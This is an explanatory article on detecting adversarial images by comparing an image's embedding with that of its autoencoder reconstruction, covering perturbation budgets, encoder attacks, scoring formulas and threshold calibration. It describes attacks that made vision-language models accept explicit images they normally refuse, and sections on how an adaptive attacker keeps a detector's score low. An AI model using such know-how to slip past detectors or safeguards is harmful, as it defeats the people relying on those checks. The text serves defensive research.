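# Detecting Adversarial Images by Comparing an Image's Embedding with That of Its Reconstruction

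## Adversarial images, encoders and autoencoders

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has changed slightly to make a neural network misread it. People usually don't notice the change. Researchers have proposed many ways to detect such images, and one uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. The detector passes each picture through the autoencoder, converts both the original and the rebuilt copy into lists of numbers called embeddings, and measures the distance between them. A large distance suggests that someone has tampered with the picture.

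*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) used adversarial images to attack commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The attacks made the models misidentify public figures and accept explicit photographs they normally refuse, with success rates between 22 and 100 percent across six models.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

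Adversarial images are a kind of *adversarial example*, a term that also covers inputs other than images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) defines the term for a classifier, a network that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. If the classifier correctly labels a natural input x, meaning one that nobody made with ill intent, then an adversarial example is an input x′ that is close to x but gets a different label. The attack is *targeted* if the attacker wants a particular wrong label and *untargeted* if any wrong label will do.

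The best-known case is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave it to an image classifier called GoogLeNet, which labelled it "panda" with 57.7 percent confidence. They then worked out, for every number in the image, whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, and moved every number by the same tiny step in the harmful direction. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3 percent confidence. In symbols,

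x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where J is the cost that training minimises, θ stands for the network's weights, y is the correct label and ε is the size of the step. For the panda ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

The *perturbation budget*, written ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make. A common budget in current work is 8/255, for pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On the original scale of 0 to 255, the attacker may raise or lower each pixel's red, green and blue values by at most 8, or about 3 percent of the full range. A red value of 120, for example, may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A change of this size is hard to see in a busy photograph but sometimes visible as grain in a clear sky.

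A budget must specify how to measure the change. The 8/255 budget limits the largest change to any single number, a measure called L∞. Other work limits the straight-line distance between the two images (L2) or the number of altered pixels (L0). All three approximate how visible the change is to a person, and researchers have not agreed on which is best.

A change of eight steps out of 255 usually has little effect when it is random, but it can have a large effect when an attacker chooses it. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the difference with a weighted sum w·x of the n numbers in an image. Adding a perturbation η changes the sum by w·η. An attacker who knows the weights raises every number that has a positive weight and lowers every number that has a negative one, each by ε, so the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels holds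 150,528 numbers, so at ε = 8/255 the sum grows by about 4,700m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and if all the weights have the same magnitude, they typically shift the sum by only about 12m. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear for small changes to add up in the same way.

### Encoders and embeddings

Many image systems today begin with an *encoder* and never produce a label. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called the image's *embedding* (or latent code). Training makes the distance between embeddings reflect how similar their content is. CLIP, an OpenAI encoder trained on captioned images, places an image's embedding near that of a fitting caption. Two photographs of dogs end up close together even if they have almost no pixels in common.

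An embedding can contain more numbers than the image it represents. *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Tong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Google's encoder SigLIP-2 that turns a 224 × 224 image into 256 lists of 1,152 numbers each, nearly twice as many numbers as the image itself contains.

In a vision-language model, the encoder usually comes first. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical case, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. A SigLIP-2 encoder, which the developers trained further, converts the picture into features. A small connecting network then merges each 2 × 2 block of neighbouring features into one token, the unit that a language model processes. The language model receives these tokens and the words of the user's question, but never the pixels. The most popular encoders for vision-language models are CLIP, SigLIP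 and InternViT, according to the survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026).

Some models have no separate encoder. In *Tuna-2*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) built one in which a simple layer cuts the image into patches and passes them directly to the main network. It beat a related model with an encoder on most tests of image understanding. Liu and colleagues still describe the encoder-first design as the most popular, and *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) states that most current systems use it.

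This design gives the attacker a different thing to aim at. An attack on a classifier's label only has to push the image across a boundary, and it does not matter where on the far side the image lands. An attack on an embedding moves the whole list of numbers towards a place of the attacker's choosing. The attacker picks a target picture t and looks for a perturbation δ that solves

maximise sim(F(x + δ), F(t)), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every number i in the image,

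where F is the encoder under attack and sim measures how alike two embeddings are. Suppose x shows a dog and t shows a fire engine. If the attack works, the language model receives something close to the embedding of a fire engine, and its answers will concern fire engines whatever the user asks. The attacker doesn't have to guess the question in advance.

### Autoencoders

An *autoencoder* joins an encoder E to a *decoder* D, a network that turns an embedding back into an image. The two are trained together until the *reconstruction* D(E(x)) resembles the original image x. The embedding is normally a bottleneck that holds much less information than the image, so the pair has to keep what is needed to rebuild typical images and discard the rest.

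A *variational autoencoder*, or VAE, adds some probability. Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, describe the usual form. For each number in the code, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread, and the decoder works from a random draw out of that distribution. Training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)),

where z is the code, q(z | x) is the distribution that the encoder produces for the image x, and p(z) is a fixed reference distribution, often a standard bell curve. The first term rewards faithful reconstruction. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises codes that stray far from the reference. Thanks to that penalty one can draw a code at random, decode it and get a plausible new picture.

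*Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026) notes that VAEs make rather poor pictures on their own. They are now used mainly as components of other models. In a latent diffusion model, a common kind of image generator, the VAE compresses images into codes, a second network learns to produce new codes by removing noise step by step, and the VAE's decoder turns a finished code into a picture. The VAE described in the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) compresses a 256 × 256 colour image from 196,608 numbers to 16,384, a twelfth as many.

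Qwen-Image-2.0 also contains a complete copy of Qwen3-VL, which processes the user's instructions and any accompanying picture. The same picture can therefore pass through two encoders in one product. The VAE's encoder learned chiefly to preserve appearance, while SigLIP-2 learned to match pictures with text. Tong and colleagues also used separate encoders in their VAE-based comparison system, because a VAE's codes are not good enough for recognising what a picture shows. They propose instead a *representation autoencoder*, which uses a frozen SigLIP-2 as its encoder and trains only the decoder, so that an autoencoder and a vision-language model can share one encoder.

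### The attacker, the detector and the receiver

Detection involves three parties. The *attacker* prepares the image. The *receiver* is the model or party that will act on it, and has its own encoder, F. The *detector* examines the image before it reaches the receiver and either passes it on or raises an alarm. For instance, a social network might run a detector on every upload before a vision-language model moderates it. The attacker succeeds only if the detector passes the image and the receiver then misreads it.

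How hard this is depends on what the attacker knows about the detector, and Carlini and Wagner distinguish three cases. Their "zero-knowledge" adversary is an *unaware attacker*, who attacks the receiver as if no detector existed. A "limited-knowledge" adversary knows the detector's design and training method but not its weights. This attacker can train a substitute the same way, design an image that gets past the substitute, and try it on the real detector. This often works because an adversarial example made against one model frequently succeeds against another, a property called *transfer*. A "perfect-knowledge" adversary also has the weights and can optimise the image against the detector directly. An *adaptive attacker* is anyone who designs the image to pass the detector as well as fool the receiver.

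Other papers call roughly the same three levels black-box, gray-box and white-box. These terms can be misleading because an attacker may know one model well and another not at all. *MagNet* (Meng, 2017), an early defence built on autoencoders, assumed that the attacker always knows the receiver's weights and varied only what the attacker knows about the defence. The reverse is quite possible with a commercial receiver, because its weights are secret but the detector in front of it may use an autoencoder that anyone can download. An attacker who learns which autoencoder the detector uses then has most of the detector's weights.

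### Why detect, and why reconstruct

The more direct remedy would be a receiver that reads adversarial images correctly. *Adversarial training*, which mixes adversarial examples into the training data, partly achieves this. Goodfellow and colleagues used it on a network that recognises handwritten digits and cut its error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4 to 17.9 percent, which is still high for such an easy task. Carlini and Wagner report that by 2017 no defence had managed to classify adversarial examples correctly, so researchers turned to detection. A detector has less to do, since it only has to flag that something is wrong with the image, not recover what the image really shows.

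Adversarial training is also often impractical because it requires retraining the receiver, and many people who want protection do not own the receiver or lack the resources to retrain it. MagNet left the protected classifier unchanged and trained only on clean images, so it did not require guessing which attack would be used. Any detector, however, will sometimes flag clean images and sometimes miss adversarial ones.

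Almost no arrangement of pixel values looks like a photograph. The case for using reconstruction rests on the conjecture that natural images occupy a thin region, or *manifold*, within the space of all possible arrangements, and that adversarial images lie slightly off it. Meng reasoned that an autoencoder trained only on clean images would learn the approximate shape of this region. Given an adversarial image just outside it, the autoencoder should return a similar image from inside, without what the attacker added. The embedding of the reconstruction would then differ sharply from that of the original, whereas a clean image would come back nearly the same and its embedding would barely change.

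Some of the evidence is encouraging. Against attackers who did not know about the defence, MagNet raised accuracy on adversarial handwritten digits above 99 percent for nine of the ten attacks that Meng tried, although *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) refuted the broader claim of robustness within months. Tabacof and colleagues attacked autoencoders on small images of digits and house numbers. Perturbations of the size that fools a classifier barely changed the reconstructions, and only much larger ones made the autoencoder reconstruct a different image. The VAEs in image generators also seem suited to the task at first sight. Their training discards fine detail that people do not notice, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), and adversarial perturbations are that kind of detail.

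The newest autoencoders fit this description less well, because they are designed to keep fine detail. The *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a shortcut that carries pixel-level information past the first stage of compression, and training images with lettering as small as 5 pixels. The developers also removed the Kullback–Leibler penalty, partly because it made reconstructions less faithful, so little about the model is still variational. The VAE in Qwen-Image-2.0 reconstructs standard test photographs with a signal-to-noise ratio of 33.42 decibels, or a typical error of about 5/255 per colour value.

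That error is of the same order as an attacker's budget of 8/255. The autoencoder alters a clean photograph almost as much as an attacker would, so the size of the pixel changes is a poor indicator of tampering. Comparing embeddings looks more promising because, as the weighted sum illustrates, an attacker aligns thousands of small changes to push the encoder one way, while an autoencoder's errors aren't aligned this way. But the comparison depends on the reconstruction removing the perturbation. An autoencoder that can copy 5-pixel lettering may also copy much of the perturbation, leaving both embeddings wrong in the same way and the gap between them small.

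## Computing the consistency score

For an image x, the detector takes these steps:

1. Encode x with the autoencoder's encoder to get the code E(x).
2. Decode that code to get the reconstruction D(E(x)).
3. Pass the original and the reconstruction through one and the same encoder.
4. Measure the distance between the two embeddings.

The encoder in step 3 can be the autoencoder's own. This gives the *same-encoder score*,

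s_E(x) = ‖E(x) − E(D(E(x)))‖,

where the double bars stand for a distance. It can also be an encoder F from outside the autoencoder, such as the receiver's. This gives the *second-encoder score*,

s_F(x) = ‖F(x) − F(D(E(x)))‖.

For example, a detector that screens images for Qwen3-VL might take E and D from an image generator's VAE and use SigLIP-2 as F. The two formulas fail on different images despite their similar form, and good results with one are not evidence that the other works.

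The extra encoding takes little time. *Déjà-VAE* (Libman, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for an image-editing tool that makes the same three passes as the same-encoder score, two through E and one through D. The tool took 204 milliseconds for a 512 × 512 image on an A100 graphics processor, compared with 152 for a single encoding and decoding. If the autoencoder is variational, the detector should use the mean that the encoder outputs instead of a random sample, because sampling gives the same image a different score each time. Tabacof and colleagues sampled in their experiments and had to average over 100 reconstructions of every image.

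*GANomaly* (Akcay, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon, 2018) uses an early score of this kind to detect weapons in X-ray scans of luggage. Its network encodes a scan, decodes it, and encodes the result with a second encoder that has the same architecture but its own weights. The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two codes. Codes from different encoders are not normally comparable, so Akcay and colleagues trained the whole network on normal scans to keep the difference small. They expected the first encoder to capture a gun in its code and the decoder, trained only on harmless luggage, to leave the gun out of the reconstruction, so that the second code would lack it too. The same-encoder score likewise works only if the perturbation changes the code and the decoder fails to reproduce what the changed code describes.

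### The pixel gap and the classifier gap

The simplest alternative skips the re-encoding and compares the two images directly, using the *pixel gap* ‖x − D(E(x))‖. According to *Nowhere to Hide* (2022), heavily perturbed images tend to reconstruct badly and stand out, while an autoencoder may filter out a small perturbation. The remaining gap is then too small to distinguish from ordinary reconstruction error. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) therefore suggests passing both images through the classifier and comparing its outputs.

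The usual measure of this *classifier gap* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(M(x) ‖ M(D(E(x)))) = Σₖ Mₖ(x) · log [Mₖ(x) / Mₖ(D(E(x)))],

where Mₖ is the probability that the classifier M gives to label k. Suppose M gives "gibbon" 99 percent and "panda" 1 percent on the original, and the reverse on the reconstruction. The gap is then about 4.5. If the two sets of probabilities agree, it is 0.

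| Score | Formula | Needs, besides the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel gap | ‖x − D(E(x))‖ | nothing |
| Same-encoder score | ‖E(x) − E(D(E(x)))‖ | nothing |
| Second-encoder score | ‖F(x) − F(D(E(x)))‖ | an encoder F |
| Classifier gap | KL(M(x) ‖ M(D(E(x)))) | a classifier M |

The classifier gap measures only changes that affect the answer, which suits a receiver with a fixed list of labels. A vision-language model has no such list, and its answer depends on the question. For such a model, the nearest equivalent is the second-encoder score with the receiver's own encoder as F, because it compares what the language model would receive from each image.

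*Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) describes two similar measurements for detecting AI-generated images. DIRE rebuilds the image with a diffusion model and measures the pixel difference between the two. AEROBLADE passes the image through a VAE and measures LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares a pretrained recognition network's activations on the original and the reconstruction. AEROBLADE's measurement is in effect a second-encoder score with the recognition network as F, but a small distance is the warning sign here, because a generator's own images pass through its VAE almost unchanged.

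### Euclidean and cosine distance

The distance between two embeddings a and b is usually either the Euclidean distance, √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)², or the cosine distance,

1 − (a·b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Cosine distance depends only on the directions of the two lists. For example, (1, 2) and (2, 4) point in the same direction, so their cosine distance is 0, but their Euclidean distance is about 2.24.

The choice between Euclidean and cosine distance doesn't matter for embeddings of length 1, because the squared Euclidean distance is then twice the cosine distance and both rank images in the same order. CLIP and similar models are trained to compare images and captions by the direction of their embeddings, so software often rescales these embeddings to length 1, and cosine distance is the natural choice. VAE codes have no fixed length, and their length may carry information that the decoder uses. Euclidean distance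 keeps this information, but it also tends to give higher scores to images with long codes. Dividing the distance by ‖E(x)‖ corrects for that.

Tabacof and colleagues used Euclidean distance to compare the codes of plain autoencoders. For VAEs, they found that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two code distributions worked better. When the two distributions have the same spreads σᵢ, this divergence equals Σ(μᵢ − μ′ᵢ)² / 2σᵢ², where μ and μ′ are the means. This is a squared Euclidean distance that gives more weight to dimensions with smaller spreads.

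Encoders such as SigLIP-2 output a separate embedding for each patch of the image, so the patch distances must be combined into one score. Averaging the distances over 256 patches dilutes a change that affects only a few of them. Taking the largest distance avoids this, but it makes every clean image's score depend on whichever patch has the largest distance.

### When the same-encoder score is blind

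The same-encoder score depends only on the image's code. If h(z) = ‖z − E(D(z))‖, then s_E(x) = h(E(x)), so two images with the same code get the same score, however different their pixels are. Such images exist because the encoder discards information, which is why *Solving Linear Inverse Problems Provably via Posterior Sampling with Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) describes the encoder of a latent diffusion model as a many-to-one mapping. An attacker can therefore keep the score low either by leaving the code unchanged or by moving it to another point where h is small.

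With a linear autoencoder, h is zero everywhere. Let V be a matrix with orthonormal columns, meaning that each column has length 1 and any two are at right angles, so that VᵀV = I. The encoder E(x) = Vᵀx measures how far the image extends along each of these directions, and the decoder D(z) = Vz adds the directions back together. Then

E(D(E(x))) = VᵀVVᵀx = Vᵀx = E(x)

for every x, and the same-encoder score is always 0. Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard linear method of compressing data, has this form. Orthonormal directions are not even necessary. As Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, set out, any linear autoencoder trained to its optimum consists of PCA followed by an invertible matrix in the encoder and the inverse of that matrix in the decoder. The two matrices cancel when the detector re-encodes.

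With a probabilistic version of PCA, which assumes random noise of variance v in the images, the score is no longer zero, but it measures only the length of the code. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, work out what re-encoding does to a code z in this model. With orthonormal directions, their formula reduces to z/(1 + v), so the score is ‖z‖ · v/(1 + v).

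Nonlinear autoencoders can be just as blind. All it takes is that E(D(z)) = z for every code z, and Libman and colleagues built autoencoders with this property out of the VAEs of the image generators Stable Diffusion and FLUX.2. They cut the image into patches of 8 × 8 pixels and set aside a few directions x₀ along which natural patches hardly vary, one for each number in the patch's code. If x₁ is the rest of the image, the new encoder is

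E′(x) = c·x₀ + E(x₁),

where c is a constant. The new decoder first runs the old one and keeps its version of x₁. It then sets x₀ to (z − E(x₁))/c, the one value that makes E′ return z.

These modified VAEs behave much like the originals. Their codes differ from the original codes by 1.3 to 5.9 percent, and their decoded pictures typically differ by one or two steps out of 255. Libman and colleagues designed them to stop pictures from deteriorating over many rounds of editing, not for detection. But a detector based on one of these VAEs would give every image, clean or adversarial, a same-encoder score of zero, apart from rounding error. So with an ordinary VAE, the same-encoder score measures a mismatch between encoder and decoder that a small correction can remove.

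In theory, this mismatch should be small. *Embrace the Gap* (2022) proves, under some assumptions, that as the noise in a VAE's model of its output shrinks to zero, the mean of the best possible encoder approaches the exact inverse of the decoder. But Cemgil and colleagues found that in VAEs trained in the usual way, the encoder does not invert the decoder. When they repeatedly encoded and decoded images of coloured digits, the digits drifted. They argue that this happens because training shapes the encoder only on a finite set of images, which does not include the decoder's outputs.

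The drift in large VAEs is considerable. When Libman and colleagues ran 179 images through Stable Diffusion 1.5's VAE repeatedly, the typical error per colour value grew from about 20/255 after 5 cycles to about 84/255 after 25. If re-encoding returned the same code, the image would stop changing after the first cycle. Rounding to 8 bits between cycles explains little of the growth, because the modified VAE's error rose only from about 10/255 to 11/255 with the same rounding. *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?* (2026) found that round trips through the VAEs of FLUX.2 and Stable Diffusion 3 mainly disturb the high-frequency part of the code, which describes fine detail. Clean images therefore have a same-encoder score well above zero, and an adversarial image stands out only if its score is even higher.

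### Targeted attacks on the encoder

A targeted attack can produce a normal-looking score even if h is far from zero on most codes. The attacker turns the embedding attack on E itself and tries to give x the code of another natural image t. Tabacof and colleagues searched for a distortion d that solves

minimise Δ(E(x + d), E(t)) + C‖d‖,

where x + d has to remain a valid image, Δ is the distance between codes, and C sets how heavily the search penalises visible changes. They had also tried to steer the reconstruction itself towards t, but this only blurred it. Attacking the code worked better because everything that the decoder draws has to pass through it.

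Suppose the attack succeeds completely and the adversarial image x′ has exactly the code of t. The decoder then draws the same picture as it would for t, and

s_E(x′) = h(E(x′)) = h(E(t)) = s_E(t).

Suppose x shows a dog and t a fire engine. If the doctored dog has the same code as the clean photograph of the fire engine, the two images get the same score. If their codes are a distance η apart, their scores differ by at most (1 + L)η, where L is the largest factor by which decoding and re-encoding can stretch the distance between two codes. The doctored image still looks like a dog, but its reconstruction looks like a fire engine, so their pixels differ about as much as those of two unrelated photographs.

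The derivation assumes that the autoencoder handles t normally and that the attacker can reach the code of t within the perturbation budget. The second assumption is more doubtful. Tabacof and colleagues tried 100 values of C on each of 25 pairs of images. The reconstruction approached the target roughly in proportion to the distortion until the codes matched, after which more distortion made no difference. Matching the codes took heavy distortion, although photographs of house numbers needed less than handwritten digits. These were small networks with codes of 20 and 100 numbers. Larger ones may be easier to attack, since Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *IMPRESS* that Stable Diffusion's reconstructions of imperceptibly perturbed paintings moved towards the attacker's target. Neither group computed the same-encoder score, so the claim that it stays normal rests on the derivation.

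Untargeted attacks on the encoder should be easier to notice. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) considers an attacker who pushes the code as far as possible from its original position, in any direction. It argues that the largest shifts come from leaving the region of natural images, where the decoder performs poorly and the reconstruction error rises. This is an intuition about what usually happens, and an attacker need not choose the largest shift.

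Combining a score based on codes with the pixel gap is an obvious precaution. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) does something similar for a network split between two machines. It checks the features that one machine sends to the other, using both their reconstruction error and the distance between their code and the codes of harmless inputs. Only the reconstruction error would help against the fire-engine attack, because the attack image's code lies among those of ordinary images.

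### A worked example

The difference between the two scores is easiest to see with an image of only three numbers, x = (1, 2, 0). The encoder E keeps the first two numbers, and the decoder D appends a 0. The second encoder F outputs the first number plus 20 times the third. An attacker who wants a small change to the image to have a large effect on F's output adds 0.1 to the third number.

| Image | E(x) | D(E(x)) | F(x) | F(D(E(x))) | Pixel gap | Same-encoder score | Second-encoder score |
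|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: (1, 2, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third number raised by 0.1: (1, 2, 0.1) | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 0) | 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| First number raised by 2: (3, 2, 0) | (3, 2) | (3, 2, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attack changes F from 1 to 3. The autoencoder removes the change, so F returns to 1 on the reconstruction and the second-encoder score is 2. The same-encoder score is 0 because the attack does not change E's output. It had to be 0, since the autoencoder is linear and its directions are the first two axes. Cosine distance would miss the attack even with F, because 3 and 1 are both positive and so, as one-dimensional vectors, point in the same direction.

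The last row of the table shows an attack that none of the scores detect. Raising the first number by 2 also moves F from 1 to 3, but the autoencoder reproduces the change exactly, so the image and its reconstruction are identical. However, this attack requires a change 20 times as large, which a tight perturbation budget would forbid.

The image (1, 2, 0.1) might also be clean, with a third number that records real texture. Its second-encoder score would still be 2, so the detector could not tell it from the attack.

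### Choosing the autoencoder

Both problems come from what the autoencoder copies and what it drops. Let r = x − D(E(x)) be the part of a clean image that it loses, and let δ′ be the part of the perturbation δ that survives in the reconstruction. If small changes affect F roughly linearly, through a matrix J, then the difference between the two embeddings is about

J·r for the clean image, and J·r + J·(δ − δ′) for the adversarial one.

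If the autoencoder copies its input too closely, δ′ almost equals δ and the added term is close to zero. If it copies too loosely, J·r is large and clean images also get high scores. The ideal autoencoder would remove the whole perturbation and otherwise lose only what F ignores.

Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020) argued in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* that autoencoders trained on pixel error have the wrong goal, because they try to reproduce whatever image they get, including any perturbation. They instead trained theirs to minimise the classifier gap on clean images, with no pixel term and with the classifier's weights frozen. The reconstruction no longer has to resemble the original and often looks like noise to a person, but the classifier gives it the right label, and a perturbation designed for the original has little effect on it. The detector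 uses the classifier gap as its score. When it flags an image, the classifier's label for the reconstruction replaces its label for the original.

A ResNet-56 classifier correctly labelled 93.15 percent of clean images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label, reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0 percent. Passing the attacked images through an autoencoder trained on pixel error raised accuracy to only 16.5 percent, while the autoencoder trained on the classifier gap raised it to 80.5 percent.

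The low accuracy with the pixel-trained autoencoder probably has a different cause from the one Vacanti and Van Looveren propose. If perturbations survived reconstruction, accuracy should fall as they grow, yet it was 16.15 percent for single-step attacks with ε of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 alike. Their autoencoder compresses each image from 3,072 numbers to 40, so it may copy images too loosely, leaving the reconstructions too blurred for ResNet-56 to recognise, whether or not the images were attacked.

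As a detector, the new autoencoder did well against attackers who did not know about it. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC, the chance that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one, was 93 percent for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 89 percent for SLIDE, another strong attack. On handwritten digits, both figures were above 99.9 percent. When the attacker had full access to the autoencoder, the CIFAR-10 figures dropped to 77 and 73 percent. These lower figures are hard to interpret because the attacker tried to make the classifier mislabel the reconstruction and did not try to keep the score low. When given the resulting images directly, the classifier still labelled 91 and 92 percent of them correctly. The test did not include an attacker who tries to fool the classifier and pass the detector at the same time.

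The same approach should work for embeddings, with an autoencoder trained to minimise the second-encoder score on clean images. Vacanti and Van Looveren partly did this by also matching the activations of a hidden layer, which raised accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack from 80.5 to 81.5 percent. The training requires the receiver's weights, which rules out most commercial models. A more fundamental problem is that it rewards the autoencoder for preserving whatever F responds to, and F responds strongly to adversarial perturbations. An autoencoder that minimised the score on every possible input would preserve the attack too, so the method works only as long as the autoencoder does badly on inputs unlike those in its training set.

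### Abnormal images that reconstruct well

Autoencoders can reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well. Bouman and Heskes prove this for PCA and linear autoencoders, with the pixel gap as the score. The autoencoder exactly reproduces any image that is a combination of the directions in V, so the pixel gap stays zero however far the image moves along those directions from all the training data.

They found similar behaviour in a nonlinear network. They trained a convolutional autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, with a code of two numbers, which let them search the whole code space for decoder outputs that the network reconstructs well. At the code (−4.2, −5.2), far from the codes of the training digits, the decoder produced a shape that resembled none of the three digits. The shape's reconstruction error was 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-reconstructed normal digit. In a network trained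 on 0s and 1s, a mixture of the two digits had an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for normal digits.

The embedding scores also fail to detect such images. If D(E(x)) equals x, any encoder gives the same output for both, so every score in the table of formulas is zero. An image whose reconstruction is only *nearly* perfect is easier to detect, because an encoder can magnify a small difference in pixels, as F does in the worked example.

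These images are not adversarial examples in the sense used here, because they were not made by slightly changing a natural picture, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 may be unable to produce similar ones. Whether the problem appeared also depended on the random starting weights and the choice of digits, and sometimes changed from one round of training to the next. This makes it hard to rule out, because a detector can do well on all the available test images and still have such gaps. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for them before relying on an autoencoder. A grid search is enough for two-number codes, and for larger codes they suggest using an optimiser to look directly for codes that cause the problem.

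### Autoencoders that re-encode consistently

Another way to improve the autoencoder is to train away the mismatch between encoder and decoder. The method that Cemgil and colleagues propose, AVAE, encodes a training image to a code z, decodes it, encodes the result to a second code z′, and adds a penalty to the usual VAE objective when the two codes differ. The penalty is proportional to

‖z′ − ρz‖² / 2(1 − ρ²),

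with ρ set to 0.975 in the main experiments. Apart from the random draws and the slight shrinkage by ρ, this is the square of the same-encoder score. AVAE in effect trains the network to have a low same-encoder score.

Cemgil and colleagues wanted an encoder that resists attack. To test theirs, they froze it, trained a linear classifier on its codes, and attacked the encoder and classifier together. With an ordinary VAE, accuracy on coloured digits fell from 93.8 percent to 5.8 percent at ε = 0.1, a large perturbation that is easier to tolerate on simple digits than on photographs. With their AVAE, it fell from 97.3 to 88.1 percent. Training the AVAE took 1.5 times as long as training an ordinary VAE. A method that generates attacks during training took 4 times as long and did slightly better at this ε.

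Photographs of faces gave mixed results. Under attack, the classifier was still right 91.5 percent of the time about whether a person had a moustache, but only about 4 percent of the faces in this collection have one, so always answering "no" would be more accurate. For smiling, which is far more evenly split, accuracy fell from 77.7 to 3.6 percent. The decoder's pictures also became slightly worse.

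AVAE training both helps and hurts detection. It lowers the scores of clean images, which makes adversarial ones easier to distinguish, and it makes the code harder for an attacker to change. But it also brings the autoencoder closer to satisfying E(D(z)) = z. A perfectly trained AVAE would satisfy this condition, so its same-encoder score would be zero for every image and couldn't detect adversarial ones. The second-encoder score doesn't have this problem, because F takes no part in the training and can still respond to what the autoencoder removes.

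Cemgil and colleagues showed that a finished VAE can be retrofitted using only images from its own decoder, which raised accuracy on attacked digits from 5.8 to 72.8 percent. Developers have since applied related training to the VAEs of image generators. *REED-VAE* (2025) trains a VAE on several consecutive encode–decode cycles so that repeated editing does less damage, and *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) fine-tunes Stable Diffusion's VAE on 100,000 images to make its codes harder to manipulate. An existing detector that switches to such a VAE needs a new baseline of scores from clean images.

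## Setting the alarm threshold

A detector flags every image that scores above a threshold. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of clean images it flags, and the *detection rate* is the share of successful adversarial images it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

Operators can collect clean images easily, but they don't know what future attacks will look like. They therefore usually choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, find the threshold that produces it on clean images, and then measure the detection rate. The acceptable rate depends on how much work each alarm creates. If a million images arrive each day and staff can inspect 200 flagged ones, the limit is about 0.02 percent. If an alarm only sends the image to a slower, more thorough model, the limit can be much higher.

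### Calibrating on clean images

*Calibration* means choosing the threshold from the scores of clean images:

1. Collect clean images from the source that the detector will serve, in the same sizes and file formats.
2. Fix everything that affects the score, including the autoencoder, the second encoder, the distance and the resizing method.
3. Score the images and sort the scores.
4. Set the threshold so that only the chosen share of the scores lies above it.
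5. Measure the false-alarm rate on a fresh set of clean images.

With 10,000 clean images and a target false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the threshold is the score that 100 of the images exceed. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses this method with a target of 2 percent. Other detectors use a fixed threshold, such as the 0.8 in *TTP* (2025), which measures how CLIP responds to padding around an image. A fixed threshold doesn't control the false-alarm rate when the images or the encoder change.

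A threshold set from a small sample can give a false-alarm rate well off target. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) calibrated a detector for a 5 percent false-alarm rate. The detector tries to rebuild the activations of a classifier's earlier layers from those of a later one, and also tests how stable the classifier's output is. When they used 100 clean images, one threshold in twenty gave a false-alarm rate of 8.3 percent or more. With 2,500 images, one in twenty gave a rate of 5.8 percent or more.

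Even with a large sample, the simple method overshoots the target about half the time. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, showed this with 1,000 simulated data sets and proposed a stricter rule. For n calibration scores and a target rate α, it sets the threshold at the kth lowest score, where k is the smallest number that satisfies

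Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(n, j) · (1 − α)ʲ · αⁿ⁻ʲ ≤ δ.

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The sum is the chance that at least k of the n scores lie below the ideal threshold, which would make the kth lowest score too low to use as the threshold. The rule keeps this chance at or below δ, typically 5 percent. With 1,000 clean images and a target of 5 percent, it leaves about 38 scores above the threshold instead of 50.

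### AUROC at low false-alarm rates

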